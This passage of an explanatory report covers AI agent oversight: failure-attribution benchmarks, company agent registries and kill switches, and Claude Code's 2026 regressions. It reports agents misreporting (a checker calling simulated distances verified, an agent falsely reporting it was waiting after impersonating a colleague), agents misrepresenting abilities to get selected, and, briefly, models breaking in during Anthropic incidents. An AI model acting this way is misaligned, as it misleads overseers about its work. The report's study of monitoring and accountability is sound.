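METR published a separate review on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. Nearly all the public evidence about the four incidents still comes from Anthropic, which built the models and kept the records. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript, which covers one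 of the seven runs, for others to study.

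## The Who-and-When benchmark: finding the step where an agent went wrong

Anthropic's investigators had full transcripts of the break-ins and still changed their minds about why the models acted as they did. Most failures that an operator has to explain are more ordinary. A team of agents gives a wrong answer, and somebody has to find the step that caused it, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which measures how often a language model can find that step from the log.

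### What the benchmark asks

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents tried to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two public test sets that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. In 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, software called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for the question. The other 58 runs, which average 29 steps, come from Magentic-One, a fixed team in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands.

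For each run, human labellers recorded the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose somebody replaces step t with a correct action, leaves everything before it unchanged and lets the run continue. If Z(t) is 1 when the new run succeeds and 0 when it fails, the decisive step is

t* = min { t : Z(t) = 1 }.

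The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. The labels are people's judgements about what would have happened, so they can be wrong.

Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the labelled agent. Step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Accuracy within a tolerance of k also counts any step at most k away as correct. If the label is step 16, for example, an answer of 15 is correct for k = 1 but fails the exact test. A tolerance suits an investigator, who will read the neighbouring steps anyway, but it makes a correct answer very easy to get on short runs. If the decisive step is equally likely to be any of 9 steps, a random guess lands within 3 steps of it 63% of the time.

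### A failed run worked by hand

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses a run from the benchmark in which the agents had to count the films shared by two top-ten rankings. The agents answered five, but the correct count is six.

| Step | What happened | Effect of correcting only this step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The web-browsing agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it | none, because the table was right |
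| 16 | The assistant agent compared the rankings, but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer* | the count becomes six |
| 19 | The team gave the answer five | the answer becomes six |

Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would fix the answer. Step 16 is earlier, so it is the decisive step, and the assistant is the responsible agent. Someone who starts from the wrong number at step 19 has to go back to a comparison that looks ordinary and check it against a table from four steps before that.

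The first error and the visible failure can be much further apart. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

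This run also shows a weakness in the definition, because the decisive step depends on which correction the reader has in mind, even though the log is the same. If the correct action at the renaming step was to look Alex up, taking it would probably have led the agent to the right person, so the renaming is decisive. If the correct action was only to leave the account alone, the agent might still have written to the wrong person, which would make the message decisive.

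Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In those 88, the first error came a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of them, Claude placed the first error before the step that people had labelled decisive, usually because an early plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption. These figures are tentative because the researchers had no second set of human annotations to compare with Claude's.

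*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) also estimates the decisive step, but by experiment. It continues a failed run many times from different points and measures how often the agent succeeds. In one coding run of 41 steps, the agent had an estimated 50% chance of success at the start. The decisive step was step 13, and the first explicit sign of failure came at step 19. Establishing this took 232 continuations. Across 47 failed coding runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through. The paper describes some runs as a "cliff" and others as "erosion". In erosion, the chance of success declines over many steps, so naming a single decisive step describes the failure poorly.

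### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model find the error. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once, then names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time and stops when it judges that the latest step contains the decisive error. In the third, it chooses which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains, so a log of 32 steps takes five questions.

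The table shows the 2025 results with GPT-4o when the model also had the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |

The halving method's results fell between those of the other two. A model that reads the whole log can see how each agent's work turned out, which probably helps it identify the agent at fault. But it must then pick one of that agent's steps, and on short runs it found the right one less often than random guessing would. A model that goes step by step examines each step more closely, but it must judge the step before seeing the consequences, and the search ends as soon as it wrongly flags one.

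When the step-by-step method was not given the correct answer, its accuracy fell to 15.3% on short runs, which is also below guessing. This matters to operators, who may know that a customer complained but not what the agent should have done.

### Results by late 2026

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reported 72.3% agent accuracy and 50.0% step accuracy on the full benchmark. Step accuracy was 58.7% on short runs and 31.0% on long ones. The paper's system, DuoTrace, learns from successful runs what normal steps look like and scores how unusual each step of a failed run is. It keeps the most unusual 20% of steps, along with the steps that called them or were called by them. A language model, Qwen3.5-plus, then looks for the error in this shorter log using an existing method called CORRECT.

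On long runs, DuoTrace's shortlist of the top 20% of steps included the labelled step 91% of the time, but the language model picked the right step in only 31% of runs. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be telling a cause from its consequences, which can look just as unusual. An investigator could use the shortlist, about 6 steps in a run of 29, and make the final choice by hand. They may still need to check the full log, because the shortlist can miss an error that looks like normal work.

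In October, Deng and colleagues reached 72.3% agent accuracy and 52.7% step accuracy with another model, GLM-5.2. Their method, DeFA, first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects.

They also reran the original methods. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it named the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. The exact score therefore understates how useful this method would be to someone who is also reading the log.

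General-purpose models have improved as well. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by simply prompting them to find the error. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of short runs and 35.7% of long ones, close to the specialised systems' results. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what the newest models can do.

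Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' activations seem to contain more information about the error than their answers do. When prompted, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the right step in at most 14.3% of short runs. A simple classifier using the model's activations identified it in 47.6%, though it had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

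Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 63 short and 28 long runs, so they apparently used only part of Who&When. Their scores and DuoTrace's therefore come from different sets of runs as well as different models.

The choice of benchmark makes an even bigger difference. A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks, and includes images and video as well as text. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error that makes the run fail, so the location of the error is known and doesn't depend on a reader's judgement.

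On a sample of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, DeFA named the right step 80.3% of the time. But GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on the same sample just by reading the whole log at once, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark with the same method. The difference therefore comes from the runs and their labels. The new labels should be more accurate, but inserted errors may also be easier to spot than errors an agent makes by itself, so a score of 80% on inserted errors may not carry over to the failures of an operator's own agents.

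Benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable, given each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent accepts it at step 7, the decisive step under the Who&When definition is step 5, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose step 7, because until then the checker could still have caught the mistake. Both answers are reasonable, but they would lead an operator to fix different agents.

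Some papers also change the information a benchmark provides. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses runs collected by Chen and colleagues but discards the record of what each agent had read before it acted, so its results on those runs are not comparable with scores obtained with the full record.

Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw Who&When logs and found that a model supplier's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark labels an agent other than the orchestrator as responsible in 21 of the 25. Those labels may still be correct, since an earlier mistake may have kept the run going until it reached the filter. But the labelled agent and step don't show that the final answer came from the harness.

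### What fuller traces add

A complete log often contains the evidence an investigator needs. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Claude annotated for Wang, Wen and colleagues, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the problem but carried on. For example, a checker noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

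However, many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. If an agent uses a wrong figure, its output alone may not show whether it misread the source or received the wrong figure from another agent.

To measure the effect, they collected full traces of 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. A program placed between the agents and their models recorded every request and response. The traces also include tool results, each agent's configuration and the system's design. A language-model agent then searched each trace for the error, with different parts of the record removed.

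| What the analyst could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes these gains as 22% for agents and 76% for steps. These are relative increases, equal to 12 and 13 percentage points. With the full trace, the analyst found the right step in about 67 of the 220 runs instead of 37. This is a large improvement, but the analyst still named the wrong step in more than two-thirds of the runs.

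Letting the analyst rerun parts of the task to test its diagnosis raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Withholding the task's correct answer from the analyst lowered step accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%.

Early errors were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One runs. The analyst found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of a run, 19% when it was in the middle third, and 8% when it was in the first. This is a serious weakness because Magentic-One's errors were concentrated near the start.

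Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as logs got longer, but hiding a random 20% of the text fields also reduced it, by an average of 8.6 percentage points. These results suggest that it is better to record everything but not give it all to the analyst at once. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent that looked up parts of the trace as it needed them had slightly higher step accuracy than a model that read the whole trace (30.3% against 28.1%).

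The inputs seem to be the most important part for an operator to keep. If an operator leaves OpenTelemetry's opt-in text recording off, their logs contain even less than the outputs-only log in this experiment.

### When people read the same log

Chen and colleagues measured how much fuller traces help language models, but people may not benefit to the same degree. Zhao reported a test of two separate logs in which people given both did no better at answering questions about the run.

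The three people who labelled Who&When spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it, or about 27 minutes of work per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Kim and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement more closely in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They hired three specialists, with between 5 and more than 10 years of experience in AI, to read the same 289 failed runs independently. The specialists marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. They took about 31 minutes on a long run and about 14 on a short one. At that rate, an operator with 100 long failures a day would need more than 50 hours of reading each day to get one opinion on each failure.

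All three specialists marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two marked 27.8%, and just one marked the other 56.1%. In and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one specialist might expect a web search first and mark its absence as an error, while another might accept starting with code.

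Part of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, since people who can mark any number of steps have more chances to differ than people who must choose one. Chen and colleagues' labellers, who chose one step per run, agreed more often. Before they discussed difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even so, an analyst could have a good reason to disagree with the official label and still lose a point.

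In and colleagues go further and argue that the poor results on earlier benchmarks came mostly from accepting only one right answer. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this, because they also used newer models and a different score. They asked each model to analyse a run three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared this ranking with the specialists' votes. On long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. Combining one answer each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss-120B raised the score to 0.50. They therefore recommend combining answers from models made by different companies and starting repairs with the steps that most of the models name.

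## Microsoft Agent 365 and other company registers of agents

An agent registry is supposed to list who is responsible for each agent and how to switch it off, which people need to know once an investigator has found the agent that made a mistake. Microsoft's registry is part of Agent 365, a product for managing agents that Microsoft released for general use on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google also offer registries.

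### Identity, owner and permissions

An agent's identity is separate from its entry in the registry. The identity comes from Entra, the Microsoft system that also manages employees' logins, and lets the agent sign in under its own name. Developers create identities from a blueprint, a template for agents of the same kind. According to Microsoft, a new identity has limited permissions, such as those it inherits from its blueprint. It can get more through an "access package", a set of permissions that the agent, its owner or its sponsor can request.

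Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes owners as technical administrators who manage an agent's configuration. Sponsors are accountable for the agent's purpose, decisions to keep or retire it, and reviews of its access. Owners are optional and can be other programs, so an agent may have no human owner even if its owner field is filled in.

A sponsor can disable an agent or reversibly delete it, but must ask an owner or administrator to bring it back, according to the Microsoft documentation that *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) reproduces. This division seems sensible because a support manager who sees wrong refunds can stop the agent immediately, and somebody who understands its settings decides when to restart it.

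To offer an agent to the whole organisation, a developer submits it for approval. In the process Microsoft described in December 2025, an administrator reads the agent's description, data sources and tools, chooses who may use it, applies a set of security policies and reviews the permissions it requests. "Delegated" permissions let the agent act for a signed-in user. "Application" permissions let it act with nobody signed in, often across the whole organisation, so they need closer review. When a developer submits an update, the old version stays in use until an administrator approves the new one.

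The shop's entry for the agent that refunded the coffee machine might look like this, with details from Agent 365, Entra and the agent's own settings.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | `refund-chat` |
| Identity | an Entra identifier, from the blueprint "customer service agents" |
| Owner | Priya, a developer |
| Sponsor | Tom, the head of customer support |
| Platform | Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running agents |
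| Data and tools | order database, refund policy, payment tool |
| Permissions | read orders, read policy pages, issue refunds |
| Status | approved on 1 July; update awaiting approval |
| Version | `2026-07-01` |
| Activity | 46 hours of run time in the past 30 days |
| Trace identifier | `refund-chat` |

With this entry, the shop can call Tom. It can also see that an update is waiting, so it has a reason to check whether the support team's rewritten instructions have gone live. The entry doesn't show that refunds above $100 need a supervisor's approval, because that limit is a rule in the payment tool. The shop would have to add the limit to the description.

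The activity figure shows little about what the agent did. The coffee machine run took 7.5 seconds, so 46 hours is about 22,000 runs of that length. According to Microsoft, the registry's overview page also counts agents with errors in their conversations, but the wrong refund produced no error, so it would not add to that count.

The permissions field can be hard to fill in. Compass Security (2026), a firm that tested Entra's agent identities, found that permissions can be set on the identity, on the blueprint in two forms, or on the account that represents the blueprint inside the organisation. The firm also met no restriction on giving agents powerful roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, including "Owner". Microsoft's admin centre has a tab for all of an agent's permissions, which an auditor should check against Entra and Azure for at least a few agents.

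### Agents from other platforms

Microsoft says Agent 365 automatically adds agents from Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder (a simpler tool inside Copilot). An operator has to find or enrol the rest.

Microsoft's "registry sync", which was in preview in May 2026, covers agents on other companies' platforms. An administrator enters credentials for Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce or Databricks Genie, and the registry copies in the agents it finds there. In the documented preview, the administrator has to start each sync manually, so the list can be out of date between syncs. Microsoft plans to add scheduled syncs later.

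The credentials are a risk. For Bedrock, Microsoft asks for an account that can run and delete agents as well as list them, because it plans to let administrators stop and delete outside agents from the registry. Anyone who stole the credentials could also stop and delete those agents.

Syncing only lists an outside agent in the register. To give the agent an Entra identity and send its activity records to Agent 365, developers have to add Microsoft's software library to the agent's code.

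Employees also install agents on their own computers. At the May release, Microsoft's security and device-management products could look for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's machine. Microsoft planned to add Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. Administrators can see which devices have OpenClaw and block the common ways of running it. The search relies on recognising known programs, so it would probably miss a script that an employee wrote.

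Foundry has a separate way to enrol an outside agent, which became generally available in November 2026. It also shows how activity records become attached to an entry. Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry, find production issues with Insights* goes through the steps for an invented travel company:

1. The developers set the agent to send OpenTelemetry traces to a Microsoft data store. Each span includes the agent's identifier, under the standard name `gen_ai.agent.id`, and the identifier of a Foundry project.
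2. They register the agent in Foundry and enter the same agent identifier.
3. They send the agent a few requests and check that the traces appear under its entry.

The agent stays where it is, and Foundry never receives its code. Foundry links the entry to the agent's activity through an identifier, which must be the same in the code and in Foundry. If the shop's developers copy the settings of `refund-chat` to build the e-mail agent and forget to change the identifier, the runs of both agents will appear under one entry. If they change the identifier in the code but not in Foundry, new traces will stop appearing there, and a busy agent will look idle. The third step is therefore worth repeating after every release.

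### Suspending and retiring an agent

An administrator who wants to stop an agent will probably try the "Block" button in the registry. Blocking an agent from Agent Builder or Copilot Studio affects Copilot, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 programs, but Microsoft says that blocking one from Foundry or SharePoint affects only Copilot Chat. The refund agent runs in Foundry and talks to customers on the shop's website, so it could keep paying refunds after an administrator blocks it.

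Disabling an agent's identity in Entra stops the agent from signing in. An administrator can disable one identity or a whole blueprint. In an emergency, a Conditional Access policy can block sign-ins for broad groups of agents across the organisation. Microsoft recommends trying such a policy in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. People can still create new agent identities under the policy, but those can't sign in either.

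Disabling the faulty agent's Entra identity may not stop the refunds, because the shop's three refund agents share one account in the payment system, which is separate from Entra. The shop can block one agent there only by changing the account's password or key, which stops all three. If each agent had its own payment account, the shop could have stopped only the faulty one.

When an administrator deletes an Agent Builder agent, Microsoft permanently removes its entry and the files that its creator uploaded. If one of those files was the old refund policy with the 60-day limit, the shop loses the best explanation of the $240 payment. The shop should save the entry and the files before deleting the agent.

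An agent can also lose its owner, as when the builder of the shop's third refund agent left the company. Agent 365 lists agents without owners and lets administrators assign new owners, but they can reassign a shared agent only if it comes from Agent Builder or Copilot Studio. The new owner gets the files the previous owner uploaded. Microsoft says Entra can automate the reassignment of sponsors.

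### The move from Entra to Agent 365

In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) described the agent registry in Entra as "a single source of truth" for all of a company's agents. Less than six months later, it closed the registry's pages. In *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026), a notice updated on 9 April, Microsoft told administrators that the pages would disappear on 1 May and that Agent 365 would then become the single source of truth. Entra would continue to manage identities. Microsoft acknowledged that it was giving administrators short notice.

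Developers who had registered their own agents through Entra's programming interface had to register them again through a new one. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned on 1 May that any agent not registered again by 15 June would stop working. Agents from Copilot Studio and Foundry were exempt. Customers had at most 45 days, and some may have had only about three weeks, because Microsoft expected to finish rolling out the new interface in late May.

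A separate Microsoft FAQ told customers that "Agent registration APIs remain supported". Although the FAQ also says that older blueprints may be missing from the new registry until somebody registers them, an administrator who read only that page could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to do.

The move shows that an operator needs a history of the registry as well as of the agents in it. Suppose the shop registered `refund-chat` again on 10 June, and in August a customer disputes a refund from May. If the new entry begins on 10 June, it can't show who owned the agent or what permissions it had in May. Microsoft lets administrators export the whole list, and a dated export every week would be a sufficient record for most purposes. It would also show which agents went missing from the list during the move.

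AWS moved its registry in the same year. Its *Comprehensive registry migration guide* gave customers from 6 August to 30 October 2026 to transfer their records to a new address, after which they would lose anything left at the old one. Another AWS document, *Synchronize records from external sources*, gave an earlier closing date of 17 September.

The AWS move also changed the record format. The old `name` field became `displayName`, and a new `name` field must be unique, either alone or in combination with a version. Registry events in the audit log also have a new source label. A saved search for the old label will miss these events without reporting an error, so the registry will appear inactive.

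### AWS and Google

AWS (2026) released its registry for general use on 31 August. It separates administrators' records from what other employees see. The full store contains every record, including drafts and rejected ones. The catalogue that employees search contains only approved records. Both cover tools, written procedures and MCP servers as well as agents. (MCP servers are programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.)

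A record starts as a draft. Its publisher submits it, and a curator approves or rejects it. Curators can later mark it as deprecated, which removes it from the catalogue. According to AWS, an administrator can also turn on automatic approval, which approves every record on submission. An auditor should check this setting before treating "approved" as evidence of a review.

In the workflow AWS describes, a developer who finds an approved agent in the catalogue still has to request credentials for it. AWS automatically detects agents across an organisation's accounts and enters them as drafts, but only if they run on its AgentCore service or behind an AgentCore gateway. Somebody has to enter the others, or give the registry an address from which it can copy their details.

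Google Cloud's registry lists agents, MCP servers, tools and "endpoints", the outside services that agents may connect to. A list of permitted endpoints could help an investigator spot connections to any other address. Google's introduction to the registry mentions access controls but no approval step.

| | Microsoft Agent 365 | AWS Agent Registry | Google Agent Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | agents, including some from other companies' platforms and some on employees' computers | agents, MCP servers, written procedures, custom records | agents, MCP servers, tools, endpoints |
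| Who approves | an AI administrator | a curator, unless approval is automatic | no approval step in the introduction |
| How entries stay current | automatic for Microsoft's own platforms; sync or added code for others | automatic for AgentCore; manual entry, release software or copying from an address for others | automatic for supported platforms; manual for others |

Each company keeps the best records of agents on its own platform. An operator that uses all three has three partial lists and needs to choose one as the main list and check it against the others.

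### Proving who an agent is and what its entry used to say

An employee who looks up `refund-chat` trusts the company's administrators to have kept the entry accurate. That is often reasonable inside one company, but the shop has less reason to trust the description that a supplier's agent gives of itself when it contacts the shop.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs for registries and agent descriptions. The table shows how each design lets a reader check an entry and tell whether it has changed.

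| Design | How a reader can check the entry | How changes reach the reader |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | the publisher logged in through GitHub and, for names based on a web domain, proved control of the domain | the reader checks again for a newer date |
| A2A Agent Cards | the card comes from the agent's own web address over an encrypted connection, but has no signature | the reader fetches the card again |
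| AGNTCY | the record has a signature and a hash | a changed record gets a new hash |
| Entra Agent ID | Microsoft's own accounts and access rules | Microsoft updates the directory |
| NANDA | a trusted party signs each claim | credentials often expire within five minutes, and the design aims to show withdrawals within a second |

The comparison favours designs with signatures and no central owner. Some of its authors were building NANDA and AGNTCY, and they had little technical documentation for Entra, so it is more useful for seeing how the designs differ than for choosing the best one. The times it gives come from the designs and were not measured in tests.

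A signature shows who published an entry and, like a hash chain, reveals later changes, but it doesn't show that the entry is true. A supplier could sign a claim that its agent "never stores customer data", and the signature would be valid even if the agent did store it.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that deals more directly with history. It stores the description of each version as a fixed file and uses the file's hash as its address, so a changed file no longer matches its address. The registry records changes in a version's status, such as "retired" or "revoked", in a separate log that it can only add to. Each entry gives the time of the change and the reason for it. Searches leave out retired and revoked versions by default. The registry also links test results, and the settings that produced them, to one exact version.

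For the disputed refund, such a log could show that version `2026-07-01` was active that day and that the shop revoked it a week later because it used an old policy page. A status field that administrators overwrite would show only "revoked". AWS already offers some of this, because its records have versions and a separate audit log lists every action on the registry.

AgentHub is an early prototype, and Pautsch and colleagues have tested only its search. They registered eight agents, in four pairs with similar abilities, and wrote 24 requests, each with one best match. Searching the agents' written descriptions put the right agent first for 20 of the 24 requests (83%) and took about half a second. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, it put the right agent first for only 74% of requests, and a search took 101 seconds. The researchers noticed that agents sometimes misrepresented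 their abilities in ways that could help them get chosen. The test was tiny, but it is a reason not to fill in a registry by asking agents what they can do.

### Registered, discovered, approved and active

A count of a company's agents can mean several things. An agent is registered if it has an entry, and discovered if a scan or another record has revealed it. It is approved if a reviewer has accepted it, and active if it has run recently. (AWS uses "discovery" differently, for employees' searches of the approved catalogue.) The shop might have agents in all of these situations:

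| Agent | Registered | Discovered by a scan | Approved | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat refund agent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E-mail refund agent | yes, as a draft | yes | no | yes |
| Finance's seasonal refund agent | no | no | no | yes |
| Last year's gift-card agent | yes | no | yes | no |

The shop has three registered agents and three active ones, but they are not the same three. The seasonal agent, the most dangerous of the four, appears in none of the registry's figures.

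Microsoft's own totals have similar gaps. The count on the Agent 365 overview page includes drafts from Copilot Studio but not from Foundry, SharePoint or Agent Builder. Microsoft also warns that registry figures and usage figures can differ slightly because they come from separate systems that update at different times.

To find unlisted agents, an operator can compare the registry with records kept for other purposes. Suppose a larger shop has 40 agents in its registry. For 30 days, it lists the agent identities in its sign-in records and the programs in its network records that sent requests to a model supplier, then checks both lists against the registry.

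| Where the agent appeared | In the registry | Not in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and network records | 32 | 2 |
| Sign-in records only | 1 | 1 |
| Network records only | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 4 | unknown |

The shop has found 43 active agents, of which 36 (84%) are in the registry and 7 are not. If the shop had checked only the sign-in records, it would have found 3 of those 7. The four registered agents with no activity may be ready for retirement, or may run only at the end of the year.

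The overlap between the network and sign-in records gives a rough estimate of how many agents remain hidden. The network records showed six unlisted agents, and two of those six also appeared in the sign-in records. If the sign-in records contain a third of all unlisted agents, and they contain three, the total is about nine. The two sets of records together showed seven, so about two are still missing.

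The estimate could easily be wrong by several agents because the numbers are so small. It also assumes that an agent missing from one record is no more likely than any other agent to be missing from the other, which is doubtful. An agent that runs on an employee's own laptop and uses a personal account would appear in neither record, so the true number is probably higher.

Matching is harder when agents share an account or use an employee's login, because they are difficult to tell apart. If all requests to a model supplier pass through one gateway, the network records may show only the gateway. Somebody has to investigate each unmatched row, and some will come from ordinary programs that call a language model but aren't agents.

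### Stale entries and stated intentions

Critics object that registries go out of date, and that an entry records what someone intended an agent to do when they filled in the form. Atlan, which sells a competing product, points out that approval shows someone looked at an agent but doesn't show that the entry is still correct. Pautsch and colleagues worry about abandoned agents whose entries still appear in searches.

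Entries can become wrong even when everyone follows the procedure. Caylent, a consulting company that works with AWS, explains that a developer can release a new version of an agent while the update to its record fails or waits for approval. Meanwhile, the catalogue shows the old approved record. If the new version of the refund agent can also issue vouchers, employees who look it up won't find that in its record.

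AWS suggests updating entries automatically by having the software that releases an agent also update its record, so nobody has to remember to do it. The update can still fail, as Caylent notes, so the release software should report the failure or stop the release. Automatic updates also can't supply the facts that matter most to an operator, such as who is responsible for the agent and why the company needs it.

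Another reply is that a record of intentions gives an investigator something to compare with the agent's behaviour. Check Point, a security company that is connecting its product to the AWS registry, plans to compare what each agent was meant to do with what it does when it runs. The entry for `refund-chat` lists the order database, the refund policy and the payment tool for it to use. If a trace shows the agent changing the purchase date on an order, the mismatch is a reason to investigate. This works only if the entry is specific, because a description such as "Helps customers with refunds" would fit almost anything the agent did.

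A stricter approach is to prevent unregistered agents from running, as Microsoft threatened to do to some agents with its June deadline. An operator that enforced this rule everywhere it could would have few unregistered agents. But a mistake in the registry could stop an agent that customers depend on, and the operator can't enforce the rule on agents that run outside the systems it controls.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a registry as proof of which agents are running. It is a weaker argument against keeping one, because sign-in and network records can reveal that an agent exists but not who should be responsible for it.

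Evidence that registries give companies a full picture comes largely from suppliers and their customers. In April 2026, AWS's *The future of managing agents at scale* quoted a Southwest Airlines executive as saying the registry "will prevent agent sprawl across the organization". At the registry's general release in August, the airline's chief information officer said it gave the platform team "complete visibility into what's deployed". Neither statement includes the number of agents the airline found outside the registry, which would test the claim.

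## Claude Code in spring 2026: three product changes and how users detected them

An operator can keep its registry up to date and still miss changes that a supplier makes to an agent's underlying software. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, that worsened its performance for some customers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, gives the dates.

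| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected | In the changelog when it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | yes |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | no |
| Instruction limiting the length of text | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | no |

All three problems were in the harness, as Willison (2026) pointed out in a blog entry also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and none of the changes altered a model. The problems also affected Anthropic's Cowork product and its Agent SDK, which customers use to build their own agents. Customers who called the models directly through the API, with their own harness, were unaffected.

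### How each change worked

Claude Code sends an effort setting with each request, and a higher setting lets the model reason for longer. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default, and some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

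The default effort level returned to high later for some customers than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release of 7 April restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who pay through the API or a cloud provider. A later Anthropic release summary shows that Pro and Max subscribers got it back only in the week of 20 April, so the lower default lasted at least 47 days for Max subscribers instead of 34. The changelog's March entry on the lower default is also incomplete. It mentions only Max and Team subscribers, but the April release moved several other groups from medium back to high.

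The fault of 26 March came from a change meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an idle session. Anthropic caches recently used prompts so that the next request doesn't have to process the same text again, but a prompt leaves the cache after a period without use. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to shorten the first request after the break.

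Suppose a developer resumes a session after a long lunch, and at two o'clock the model limits a program to three retries because each retry costs money. Claude Code was meant to keep that new reasoning in the prompt, but it repeated the deletion with every request for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning. By three o'clock, the prompt would show that the model had set the limit but not why, so the model might raise it or repeat a search it had already done. Each deletion also changed the prompt, so it no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

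The transcript on the developer's computer would probably not have revealed the fault. Each request from Claude Code included an instruction for Anthropic's server to discard the old reasoning, so the transcript could contain reasoning blocks that the model never received.

The April instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls, and of 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, released the same day, tends to write at length. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, this instruction accounted for a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, possibly because the text between tool calls also serves as the model's working notes.

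### Why Anthropic did not find the problems sooner

Anthropic knew before release that medium effort would reduce quality somewhat, but misjudged how much users would mind. Its tests did not detect the other two problems.

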